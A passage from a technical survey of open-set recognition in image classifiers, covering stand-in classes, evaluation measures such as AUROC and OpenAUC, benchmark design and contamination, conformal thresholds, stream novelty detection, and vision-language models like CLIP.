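$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{d(F(x),\,P_c)}}{\sum_k e^{d(F(x),\,P_k)}}$$

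A cat at distance 6 from "not cat" and 2 from "not dog" gets a probability of 0.98 for "cat". A fox at distance 2 from both gets 0.5 for each. Another penalty limits how far known images can move away, so the known classes settle around the edge of a bounded region, leaving the middle for unknowns.

Class anchors are fixed points, one for each known class. Training pulls the images of a class towards its anchor and away from the others. If the anchors are (10, 0) for cats and (0, 10) for dogs, a cat at (9, 1) is 1.4 from its anchor, while a fox at (4, 3) is 6.7 from the nearest one. A distance threshold of 5 accepts the cat and rejects the fox. *SmoothOperator* adjusts related losses.

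Neither arrangement controls where an unseen class lands, so a fox with a dog's features will sit beside the dog anchor. The benefit of reciprocal points also seems to disappear on larger tasks. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compared ordinary training with ARPL+CS, a version of reciprocal-point training that adds generated images. With the largest logit as the score, ARPL+CS raised AUROC on TinyImageNet from 0.813 to 0.848. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes known, it reached 0.746 on the Hard set of unknown categories, against 0.751 for ordinary training. The gap was larger on closely related bird species, where ARPL+CS reached 0.755 and ordinary training 0.793.

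### Stand-ins from the incoming data

In *Known Meets Unknown* (November 2025), Zhao, Fang and colleagues take their stand-ins from the inputs they have to classify. They add random noise to a trained network's weights several times, average the resulting predictions, and measure how far this average is from the original prediction. Predictions change more for known inputs, so the researchers flag the inputs with the smallest change as unknown. They then train a second classifier on the flagged inputs and the known training data, and use it to look for more unknowns among the rest. A decision tree trained on the enlarged set makes the remaining decisions.

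On three datasets, SCADA, GAS and ELECTRA, with half the classes unknown, Zhao and colleagues report better results on most measures than five earlier methods, including OpenMax and PostMax. They chose the noise level and the threshold with validation data that contained the unknown classes, which a developer facing truly new classes would not have. The noise they chose for SCADA had a standard deviation four times that of the weights. Predictions averaged over networks with that much noise probably depend little on the input. If so, the first step mostly measures the original network's confidence.

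### From stand-ins to other unknowns

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) tests the approach most directly. It uses the three selections of ImageNet classes from Palechor and colleagues, which come with separate stand-in classes and unknown classes. The networks trained on some images of the stand-in classes and were tested on others, along with images of the unknown classes, which appeared only in the test. The table gives AUROCs for the largest softmax value, first for networks with ordinary training, then for networks trained with the entropic loss.

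| Known classes | Stand-in classes | Unknown classes | AUROC on stand-in classes | AUROC on unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | Other four-legged animals | Objects, food and vehicles | 0.781, 0.993 | 0.881, 0.966 |
| Hunting dogs | Other hunting dogs | Toy dogs, foxes and other four-legged animals | 0.702, 0.918 | 0.773, 0.818 |
| Mixed classes | Related mixed classes | Related mixed classes | 0.736, 0.912 | 0.801, 0.834 |

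Training with stand-in classes also improves rejection of unknown classes, but by much less than it improves rejection of the stand-ins. Scores on the unknown classes started higher and had less room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference. In the mixed test, the entropic loss closed two thirds of the gap to a perfect score on the stand-in classes and a sixth of the gap on the unknown classes.

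With the largest logit as the score, even that gain disappeared in the harder tests. AUROC on the unknown classes rose from 0.969 to 0.979 for the dog breeds, fell from 0.852 to 0.829 for the hunting dogs and stayed at about 0.835 for the mixed classes. Adding a "none" class, scored by softmax, helped a good deal on the stand-in classes but changed the results on the unknown classes by only about 0.01 in either direction. PROSER, reimplemented on the ordinary networks, beat the softmax baseline on the unknown classes only for the hunting dogs, with an AUROC of 0.798 against 0.773.

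Wang and colleagues found something similar for outlier exposure. It worked very well on the small images of CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, AUROC on textures rose from 0.915 to 0.988, and with some CIFAR-10 classes held out, it rose from 0.925 to 0.963. On TinyImageNet, however, AUROC fell slightly, from 0.813 to 0.802. They then trained ResNet-50 networks on larger tasks, with outliers from either Places, a collection of scenes, or YFCC15M, a very large collection of online photos. All the figures below use the largest logit.

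| Unknown classes | Ordinary training | Outliers from Places | Outliers from YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Easy | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.794 |
| ImageNet, Hard | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.726 |
| Bird species, Hard | 0.793 | 0.738 | 0.703 |
| Aircraft models, Hard | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.666 |

Their explanation is that the outliers in the small tests happened to resemble the test unknowns. They used image features to find each unknown test image's nearest neighbours among the outliers, then averaged the distances. Detection was better when the average distance was smaller. The outlier sets contained the images most similar to the unknowns in the small tests, but often didn't in the large ones. A second problem may be that some photographs in huge unsorted collections show known classes. Training on those as outliers teaches the network to be unsure about classes it should recognise.

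### Choosing stand-ins near the known classes

Defenders of the approach can reply that scenes and random photographs are poor stand-ins for an unfamiliar bird. Dhamija and colleagues found that digit networks trained with letters as stand-ins also rejected CIFAR photographs, while networks trained with CIFAR photographs did not learn to reject letters. A network can tell photographs from digits by something trivial, such as texture, but it has to learn what distinguishes a digit to tell digits from letters. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar effect with text, where outliers edited to look more like the known data produced better detectors.

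This reply explains Wang and colleagues' bird and aircraft results well. It explains the ImageNet comparison less well, which used stand-ins close to the known classes, as advised. The benefit was largest for dog breeds, where the unknowns were further from dogs than the stand-ins were. A boundary tight enough to keep out wolves will usually keep out lorries too, but one that keeps out other hunting dogs may still let in a fox, which can resemble the known dogs in a different respect.

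Training on more varied outliers helps networks detect unknown classes. Hendrycks and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is related to AUROC but stricter when unknowns are rare. It was 0.785 with 10 classes, 0.851 with 30 and 0.853 with 50, so adding classes of this kind beyond 30 brought little further benefit. Emphasizing outliers close to the known classes also has a drawback. When the researchers gave difficult outliers more weight, the networks got better at detecting the hardest unknowns but slightly worse at detecting plain noise.

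## How novelty detection is measured

Most of the comparisons so far use AUROC, which doesn't measure whether known images get the right label and averages performance over every possible threshold. A deployed classifier has to return labels and use a single threshold, so a classifier with a higher AUROC than another can still be worse in practice.

### Counting only correctly labelled images

The six skin images from the earlier example can show this. Classifier A gives them the same scores as before but labels the melanoma a mole. Classifier B labels all three known images correctly but gives the basal cell carcinoma a lower score.

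| Image | Class | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | known | 0.95 (wrong label) | 0.95 |
| Mole | known | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Eczema | unknown | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | known | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Scar | unknown | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Wart | unknown | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A ranks the known image higher in eight of the nine pairs and B in seven, so AUROC favours A, by 0.89 to 0.78.

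Dhamija and colleagues introduced a curve that also checks the labels, the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve. For each threshold $\theta$ it plots two shares against each other:

$$\text{CCR}(\theta) = \text{share of known inputs with } s(x) \geq \theta \text{ and the right label}$$

$$\text{FPR}(\theta) = \text{share of unknown inputs with } s(x) \geq \theta$$

CCR stands for "correct classification rate". The table gives the best CCR that each classifier can reach for a given number of accepted unknowns.

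| Unknown images accepted | CCR of A | CCR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 of 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 2/3 | 1 |

B is at least as good as A everywhere. When the threshold accepts everything, as in the last row, CCR equals the closed-set accuracy.

*OpenAUC* (2022) condenses the curve into the area under it, which equals a probability over pairs of one known input $x_k$ and one unknown input $x_u$:

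$$\text{OpenAUC} = \Pr\big(x_k \text{ gets the right label and } s(x_k) > s(x_u)\big)$$

A's mislabelled melanoma now loses all three of its pairs, so A scores 5/9, or 0.56, against 0.78 for B.

Many papers instead report closed-set accuracy alongside AUROC. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because neither number reflects which images the classifier gets wrong. If A had mislabelled the basal cell carcinoma instead of the melanoma, its accuracy and AUROC would be the same, but its OpenAUC would rise to 0.67. A threshold high enough to reject a wrong label with a score of 0.60 can keep more correct labels than one high enough to reject a score of 0.95. *OpenAUC* proves that adding or multiplying accuracy and AUROC doesn't fix this.

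Some older measures are worse at showing whether a system detects unknowns. The open-set F-score combines precision and recall over the known classes only, and under mild conditions a system that accepts every unknown input as known can match the F-score of one that rejects many. Normalised accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy on known and unknown inputs. On TinyImageNet, it was highest at a threshold that rejected very few unknowns.

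OpenAUC has its own weakness because it averages over the whole curve, including the part where the system accepts most unknowns, and a self-driving car would never operate there. Suppose a threshold rejects a share $a$ of known inputs. Every unknown it accepts scores higher than every known input it rejects, and each such pair lowers OpenAUC. The share of unknowns accepted is therefore at most $(1 - \text{OpenAUC})/a$. With an OpenAUC of 0.95, a threshold that rejects 10% of known inputs accepts at most half the unknowns. For a threshold that rejects 5%, the bound is 100%, which provides no guarantee.

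The choice of measure also changes how real methods rank. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, thresholding the largest logit gave the highest AUROC in every test. The table compares this method with OpenMax on an ordinary network trained on dog breeds, with objects, food and vehicles as unknowns. The last three columns give CCR when the threshold accepts 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the unknowns.

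| Detection score | AUROC | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 0.969 | 14.2% | 50.3% | 65.6% |
| OpenMax | 0.920 | 27.9% | 55.4% | 61.6% |

A developer who can tolerate very few accepted unknowns should prefer OpenMax here, despite its lower AUROC.

### When unknowns are rare

AUROC, FPR95 and the OSCR curve are calculated from rates measured separately on known and unknown inputs, so they do not depend on how common unknowns are, but the fraction of rejected inputs that are actually unknown does. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 images, 100 of them from unknown classes, and its threshold accepts 95% of the known images and 30% of the unknown ones. It rejects 495 of the 9,900 known images and 70 of the 100 unknown ones, so about one in eight of the 565 rejected images is actually unknown.

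If half the images were unknown, the same detector at the same threshold would raise 3,750 alarms, and 93% of them would be correct. Benchmarks are usually closer to this even split. For example, the ImageNet comparison by Vaze and colleagues used 50,000 known and 50,000 unknown test images.

If 1% of 10,000 images are unknown and a detector catches 70 of those 100, half of its alarms will be right only if it rejects 70 known images, or about 0.7% of them. FPR95 does not measure performance at that threshold.

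The rarity of unknown images also affects whether rejection is worthwhile. A classifier that accepts everything mishandles the 100 unknown images. The detector mishandles 525, namely the 495 known images it rejects and the 30 unknown ones it accepts (assuming that the rejected known images would have been labeled correctly). It avoids 70 wrong acceptances but adds 495 false alarms, so it is better only if accepting an unknown image does more than about seven times as much harm as a false alarm. That may well be true of a missed cancer, but it probably isn't true of a mislabeled picture in a photo album.

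### Random splits and openness

Lawrence Neal and colleagues set up the tests that much later work uses. In each test, researchers leave some classes of a small dataset out of training and average the results over five random choices of classes. In two of the tests, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, the known classes come from CIFAR-10 and the unknown ones from CIFAR-100.

The usual measure of difficulty was openness, which Scheirer and colleagues proposed in 2013. In a common form, with $K$ known classes and $U$ unknown ones, it is

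$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2K}{2K + U}}$$

Openness is 0 when there are no unknown classes and approaches 1 as their number grows. Vaze and colleagues obtained the AUROCs below by using the largest logit of a well-trained ordinary classifier as the score.

| Test | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.993 |
| House numbers | 6 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.971 |
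| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 0.63 | 0.965 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 0.57 | 0.830 |

A benchmark's openness is a poor predictor of its difficulty. CIFAR+50 is far more open than the CIFAR-10 test, but models get a higher AUROC on it. In an experiment on ImageNet, raising the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

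These tests also don't show what a classifier has detected. In CIFAR+10, the known classes might be aeroplanes, cars, ships and lorries, and the unknown ones might include bees, porcupines and babies. A network could separate the two groups by background or texture. A network trained on four kinds of vehicle also has little basis for learning what sort of difference makes a new class.

### Benchmarks graded by similarity

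Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to address both problems. Three of its four datasets each cover one kind of thing (birds, cars or aircraft), so a new class means a new species or model. For the birds, annotators had marked 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. The researchers calculated how often each attribute appears in each species and used those frequencies to sort the unknown species by their resemblance to the known ones.

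For ImageNet, they used its tree of categories, in which "elephant" sits below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". They sorted the candidate categories by their total distance through the tree to all 1,000 known classes, and took the Easy and Hard sets from that list. The total can be misleading, because a category far from most known classes may still be very close to one of them.

| Known classes | AUROC, Easy | AUROC, Hard | OSCR, Easy | OSCR, Hard |
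|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 0.883 | 0.793 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| 50 aircraft models | 0.907 | 0.823 | 0.868 | 0.798 |
| 1,000 ImageNet categories | 0.787 | 0.728 | 0.670 | 0.634 |

These results use the largest logit of a ResNet-50. The OSCR columns give one number for each curve, presumably the area under it. That number falls less than AUROC between the two sets, at least partly because a misclassified known image counts as a failure on both sets.

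The three ImageNet protocols by Palechor and colleagues also vary the similarity between known and unknown classes. The negative classes in the table substitute for unknown classes during training and tuning.

| Protocol | Known classes | Negative classes | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 dog breeds | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animals |
| 2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
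| 3 | 151 mixed | 97 mixed | 164 mixed |

With ordinary training and the largest logit as the score, CCR at a threshold that accepts 1% of the unknowns falls from 50.3% in the first protocol to 28.0% in the second and 21.1% in the third. AUROC falls much less steeply. Confusion between known classes can't explain the drop in CCR, since closed-set accuracy is highest in the third protocol.

Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) used a finer scale in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*. They took iNat2021, which contains photographs of 10,000 species, and trained one set of networks on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species. They graded every other species by the number of steps up the biological classification to its nearest common ancestor with a known species. An unknown bird in the same genus as a known one is one step away, while plants and fungi are seven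 steps away. Because the scale uses the closest known species and not a sum, a single near relative makes a species count as near.

For unknown classes one step from the known ones, AUROC was only 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. Detection generally improved with distance. The largest logit worked best for detecting the nearest unknowns, while disagreement within an ensemble worked best for the furthest.

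Lang and colleagues also tried a training method that discourages features shared by whole groups of species, such as a genus or family. It raised AUROC at one step from 0.680 to 0.699 for birds but made distant unknowns harder to detect. A benchmark with only distant unknowns would have shown only the decline in performance.

### Known objects in "unknown" images

Contrary to the pattern, plants and fungi, at seven steps, were harder to detect than the animals at six. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants looked familiar to the networks because they had appeared in the backgrounds of bird and insect training photographs.

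A related problem is contamination, where a test image counted as unknown shows a known object. A photograph filed under "kitchen" may contain a toaster that the classifier was trained to recognise. If the classifier accepts the image and answers "toaster", the test records an error.

The effect on AUROC is easy to estimate. Suppose that a share $c$ of the "unknown" images score just like known ones, and that the detector's AUROC on the rest is $A$. The test then measures

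$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,A + \frac{c}{2}$$

If 40% of the test samples labeled unknown actually belong to known classes, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 appears to have 0.77, and a perfect one appears to have 0.80. This contamination also shrinks the differences between methods, so a true improvement of 0.10 shows up as 0.06. It distorts FPR95 more, because even a perfect detector would seem to accept 38% of the unknowns.

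Rabinowitz and colleagues reported an overlap of over 40% for the Easy and Hard ImageNet sets. However, one nearest-neighbour score reached 0.86 on the Easy set. By the formula, this would be impossible if more than 28% of the images scored exactly like known ones, which suggests that at least some of the overlapping images can be distinguished from known ones. The contamination is serious but probably less damaging than the share of overlapping classes implies.

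To build NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), Julian Bitterwolf, Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein checked the individual images for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 known classes. Comparing class names would not have been enough, because a photograph can contain objects other than the main subject its class name describes. GHOST's AUROC is 0.91 on NINCO and 0.81 on the Hard set, whose classes are closer to the known ones. Contamination of the Hard set with known objects may also explain part of the difference.

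A test can also overstate how well a network detects novel classes. If the network's pretraining included the "unknown" classes, its features may already separate them. To avoid this, Lang and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. To pretrain on ImageNet, they would first have had to remove 269 categories of wild animals.

### Setting the threshold

On the six skin images, classifier A separates known from unknown best at a threshold of 0.85, with only one mistake. But choosing 0.85 requires knowing that the eczema scored 0.82. A developer facing new classes has no such information, so tuning the threshold to the test unknowns gives a result that nobody could obtain in use.

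Palechor and colleagues criticise a common version of this practice, in which studies report a macro-F1 score, the average of the F-scores of all the classes, and pick a separate threshold for each class on the test set. The same image can then count as belonging to two known classes and to the unknown class at once. Using test unknowns to choose any other setting, such as a noise level or the number of distances in OpenMax, is also a problem.

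Tuning on negative classes is legitimate, but the settings may not work as well on other unknown classes. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* evaluates the Extreme Value Machine, which judges an image by its distance to training images, scaled by how close other classes come. On dog breeds, with a network trained on negatives and a threshold that accepted 1% of the unknowns, its CCR was 3.1%, compared with 40.8% for the largest softmax value. The study attributes this result to the difference between the negatives used for tuning and the unknowns in the test. That can only be part of the reason, because the method was also far behind on new images of the negative classes, at 17.6% compared with 60.5%.

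The remaining option is to set the threshold on known images alone, which allows a guarantee about false alarms. Take 99 known images that the network didn't train on, and give a new image the value

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of the 99 images with a score as low or lower}}{100}$$

The detector rejects the new image if $p \leq 0.05$. If the image belongs to a known class and comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so the chance that it lands in the lowest five and is falsely rejected is at most 5%. This is the basic idea of conformal prediction, which works with any detection score. It does not guarantee how many unknowns the detector will catch.

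The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration images, so any one threshold can be somewhat off. *Photometric classification and out-of-taxonomy detection of ZTF transients with FLARE* (2026) describes a system for finding unusual objects in a sky survey, which uses the same kind of formula. In two tests, thresholds meant to flag 1% of ordinary objects flagged 1.4% and 0.9% of a fresh sample.

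Conformal methods can also return a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that the standard version fails when new classes appear, because its sets contain only labels that have already occurred. If the next input has a 50% chance of belonging to a new class, the set has at most a 50% chance of containing the true label, whatever probability was chosen.

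Their remedy is a "joker", an extra symbol that stands for every unseen label. The method tests whether the new input could belong to a new class and adds the joker to the set if it can't rule that out. The test is related to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's classic estimate of the chance of meeting a new species, which is based on the number of species seen exactly once. If 20 species appear only once among 1,000 photographs, the chance that the next photograph shows a new one is about 2%.

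With the joker, the sets reach their target even with infinitely many possible classes. But the guarantee covers all inputs together, so if 1% of inputs belong to new classes, a method could always leave out the joker and still meet a 90% target. The guarantee also requires exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the examples carries no information. A rare bird that nobody happened to photograph fits this assumption, but a disease that emerged after the training data were collected violates it, as do the benchmarks above, where researchers deliberately removed the unknown classes from training.

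### Raising an alarm in a stream

A camera in a nature reserve sends a stream of images, and a new species may start to appear at any time, so the system has to notice the change as well as judge single images. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts the first alarm within a fixed window after the change as a true detection, further alarms in that window as repeats, and alarms outside any window as false. With a window of 100 images, an alarm 60 images after the change is true, another at 80 is a repeat, and one at 300 is false.

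The benchmark concerns detectors that monitor a classifier for declining performance, which requires some feedback on its answers. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026) uses a harder test on tabular data, in which the competing methods get labels only for the first part of the stream and a new class may make up as little as 5% of the later examples.

Detecting novelty faster means accepting more false alarms. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024), a doctoral thesis, measures this tradeoff for blocked rain gauges, which wrongly report that no rain has fallen. In a network of gauges in Oklahoma, one method took an average of 42 days to detect a blockage when the false alarm rate was capped at 5%, and 23 days when it was capped at 10%.

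The thesis also introduces Novel-SS, a benchmark built from photographs by 225 automatic cameras in Serengeti National Park. A classifier trains on ten kinds of animal, including zebras, giraffes and elephants. Each trial then has three stages:

1. The system classifies 500 images without any novelty.
2. It classifies 1,500 more, some of which may show something new, such as a cheetah or a baboon. For every ten images it may ask for the correct labels of up to five. Nobody tells it when this stage begins.
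3. It classifies a final 1,000 images without help.

Other trials introduce new behaviour, unfamiliar combinations of known species or behaviours, or new conditions such as night and fog.

Tematelewo's example system gives every image a novelty score, based partly on the largest logits. It compares the scores of the 40 most recent images with those of the first 300 using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When the gap is larger than chance would likely produce, the system raises an alarm and begins requesting labels, starting with the images with the highest scores.

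Repeated testing makes at least one false alarm more likely. If a test gives a false alarm 1% of the time, 200 independent tests have an 87% chance of giving at least one. Tematelewo therefore simulated 1,000 whole trials without novelty and chose a threshold that gave a false alarm in 10% of them.

In the actual trials, the system raised one false alarm, requesting 570 labels when nothing new appeared, and missed one real change, requesting none when known behaviours occurred in new combinations. In the trial with new species, it requested 720 of the 750 available labels, which implies that the alarm came roughly 60 images into the second stage. Each type of trial was run only once, so these results can't establish how often the system fails.

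Retraining on those labels before the final stage helped little. The system's average F-score for the new species was 0.07, compared with 0.05 for a system that ignored novelty. Tematelewo attributes the poor result to a complete failure to learn the rarer species, and suggests requesting a few labels as a check on the alarms, since they could expose a false alarm or reveal a change that the test had missed.

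## Pretrained and vision-language models

A network trained only on cats and dogs may not learn the features that distinguish a fox. Developers can first pretrain it on a large, varied collection of images and then adapt it to the known classes. It may then have features it would not have learned from those classes alone, and the pretraining images may have included foxes.

The vision transformer that broke the accuracy trend in the ImageNet tests by Vaze and colleagues was an early sign that pretraining might compromise such tests. It had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection behind the Easy and Hard sets, so its result may show only that it had already seen some of the "unknown" categories.

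If an unknown class is one without labelled training examples, those categories were never unknown to the transformer. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, Ming and Li (2023) instead define known classes by the task. A fox is then unknown to a cat-or-dog classifier even if the network saw thousands of foxes in pretraining. This definition suits users, who want the fox rejected either way, but it makes test results harder to interpret because success no longer shows that the network can detect a class it has never seen. Classes that are unknown only in this sense are called "unlisted" below.

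### Better features and higher confidence

Strong pretrained features don't guarantee that a classifier will reject unknown classes. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, replaced the ResNet-50 backbone of an aircraft classifier with DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. When the system used a softmax threshold to decide which images to accept, the share of known aircraft it accepted and labelled correctly rose from 10.1% to 49.5%. But among unknown aircraft that the classifier labelled with at least 0.9 confidence, the share accepted also rose, from 48.4% to 86.9%.

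The comparison is uneven because the ResNet-50 system correctly accepted so few known aircraft that its lower figure is unimpressive. The comparison does show that a much better network can still be confidently wrong about unknown classes that resemble known ones.

Chen and colleagues propose testing whether there is enough evidence that an image belongs to its predicted class. They check how close the image is to that class's training examples, whether another class fits about as well, and whether the nearest neighbours share the predicted label. Only the weakest result counts, so a good result on one check can't make up for a failure on another. They combine this with a measure of how far the image's features depart from the directions in which known images vary.

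On ImageNet, with 500 known classes and unknowns from the Hard set, a softmax threshold accepted 76.3% of the high-confidence unknowns and rejected 26.3% of the known images. The new method accepted 33.6% and rejected 23.8%. On aircraft, the new method accepted 7.1% of the high-confidence unknowns but rejected 69.8% of the known aircraft.

### How CLIP chooses a label

A vision-language model learns from images paired with text. CLIP, the best-known model of this type, has one encoder that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for text. Pretraining on a huge collection of web images and captions brings the two vectors of each matching pair close together.

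To classify a picture, a developer writes a list of labels as short phrases, such as "a photo of a cat". If $g(x)$ is the image vector and $f(t_k)$ the vector for phrase $k$, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s_k(x) = \frac{g(x) \cdot f(t_k)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert f(t_k)\rVert}$$

The model predicts the label with the highest similarity. A softmax over the listed labels can turn the similarities into confidence values. The similarities are usually multiplied by a large constant first, about 100 in CLIP.

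Suppose a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 0.26 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.22 to "a photo of a cat". CLIP multiplies the similarities by 100, so the two differ by 4 and it answers "dog" with a softmax value of 0.98. If the developer adds "a photo of a fox" and its similarity is 0.31, CLIP answers "fox" with a value of 0.99. The first answer was wrong because the list had no label for foxes, even though CLIP had already learned to recognize them.

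### When the right label is missing

In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested how often vision-language models mistake novel classes for known ones. They showed six models each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images twice, first with all 1,000 labels and then with the image's own label removed, so every answer in the second round counted as an error. They wanted to know whether a threshold could separate these errors from the correct answers in the first round.

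The table gives results for three of the models, using the largest softmax value to decide which answers to accept. The last two columns show the share of accepted answers that are correct and the share of second-round errors that are accepted, both at a threshold that keeps 95% of the correct answers. The second share is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Accuracy with full list | AUROC | Accepted answers that are correct | Errors accepted |
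|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 0.797 | 46.2% | 69% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 0.828 | 52.8% | 65% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 0.839 | 54.7% | 62% |

The test is hard because removing one dog breed leaves many others on the list. It is also somewhat unfair. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation images of 625 ImageNet classes and found that 37.9% showed objects from more than one class. If a photograph shows a person in a T-shirt and sunglasses, removing "sunglasses" from the list leaves "T-shirt" as a correct answer, but the test would score it as an error. The true error is therefore probably lower than the figures in the table, but it is unclear by how much.

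Object detectors built on vision-language models also failed. These systems must find each object as well as name it. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct detections, at most 22% of the accepted detections were correct, even though most of the detectors had a "background" option.

Giving a vision-language model more class names, even every noun in the dictionary, may not help it reject novel classes. When Miller and colleagues added related categories to the ImageNet list, both accuracy and rejection got worse. Each extra label is another chance for a wrong match. The label "dingo" might match a dingo, but it could also match some of the dogs.

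### Adding labels for everything else

A negative label is one the developer adds only to reject whatever matches it. If "fox" is a negative label in the earlier example, the system rejects the fox without having to report its name. Choosing negative labels is difficult because the developer does not know which novel classes will appear.

Miller and colleagues tried random strings of two to eight letters, such as "braxl". These strings are meaningless, but their text vectors can still be closer to an image's vector than the vector of any listed label.

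| Model and negative labels | Accuracy with full list | Errors when the right label is missing |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, none | 62.1% | 50,000 |
| CLIP, 2,500 random words | 57.3% | 35,092 |
| ImageBind, none | 76.8% | 50,000 |
| ImageBind, 2,500 random words | 68.4% | 22,872 |
| SigLIP, none | 75.7% | 50,000 |
| SigLIP, 2,500 random vectors | 21.1% | 2,258 |

ImageBind's trade-off looks good when half the images are unlisted, but it gets worse as unlisted images become rarer. In a stream of 10,000 images with 100 unlisted ones, the same rates would catch about 54 of the 100 and lose roughly 840 correct labels. The SigLIP row, which uses random vectors in place of words, is the extreme case, where the model rejects nearly everything.

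Some of the removed errors were also easy ones, which a threshold would have rejected anyway. With CLIP, the 2,500 words removed almost 15,000 errors but raised the share of correct answers at the 95% threshold only from 46.2% to 49.8%.

Later methods choose the negatives more carefully. NegLabel uses real words, and its successor InterNeg selects them by the distance between images and text, which the model also uses to classify. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) prompts a multimodal language model for lookalikes of each known class. Its example prompt pairs "husky dog" with grey wolf, black stone and red panda. The prompt specifies categories outside the known class's own group, so it would be a poor source of negatives for a dog-breed classifier, where an unknown class is most likely to be another breed.

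### What fine-tuning changes

Developers often adapt a pretrained model to their own classes, and the effect on rejection depends on how much of the model they change.

Prompt learning keeps both of CLIP's encoders fixed and replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned from a few labelled images. Ming and Li used 16 images per class from Caltech-101, a collection of varied objects. With the highest image-text similarity as the detection score, prompt learning cut average FPR95 from 38.0% to 5.9%. Much of that gain was possible without any training. A softmax with a higher temperature than CLIP's default gave 15.3% before prompt learning and 5.0% after it.

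The unknowns in these tests were scenes, textures and nature photographs, so they were mostly far from the known classes. With car models as the known classes, even the unadapted CLIP had an FPR95 of about 0.1%, but this is little evidence that it could reject a new car model. On ImageNet, the best FPR95 was 37.7%, barely better than the 38.2% of a larger CLIP without adaptation. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found that prompt learning aimed at accuracy doesn't necessarily help with outliers. Adding a loss that pushes artificial negatives away from the class prompts lowered FPR95 by 4.5 points.

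Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, is riskier. It generally made CLIP more accurate, but *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that some fine-tuned versions detected unknowns worse than the original. Versions also trained on ImageNet-12K, which has far more categories than the usual 1,000, generally did better. As with the vision transformer, some of that improvement could come from training on classes similar to the unknown ones.

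One explanation is that the last layer starts out untrained, and the layers below it change to fit it. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compared full fine-tuning with training only the last layer. Full fine-tuning was 2% more accurate on familiar data but 7% less accurate on shifted data. Training the last layer first and then the whole network avoided most of the damage. These figures are for labelling known classes in unfamiliar conditions, so they support the explanation but don't show that the same two steps would improve rejection of novel classes.

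In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues tracked DINOv2 as it trained on specialised images. As training went on, its features varied along fewer directions and detection errors tended to rise. The table shows results for the networks at the end of training, using the Mahalanobis distance. Here FPR95 is the share of known images flagged as unknown when the threshold catches 95% of the unknown ones, the reverse of the usual definition.

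| Network | Images from other domains | Unseen classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, unchanged | 1.1% | 81.2% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned with a teacher | 21.5% | 64.2% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned with a teacher | 13.9% | 59.1% |

As in *Domain Feature Collapse*, fine-tuning made images from other domains harder to detect and new classes within the domain easier. During training, the network also has to predict some of the features of a "teacher", an unchanged copy of DINOv2. It predicts the part that doesn't separate the known classes, which stops it from discarding that information. This helped detect both kinds of unknown, but even the best network flagged 59% of known images as unknown to catch new classes from the same domain.

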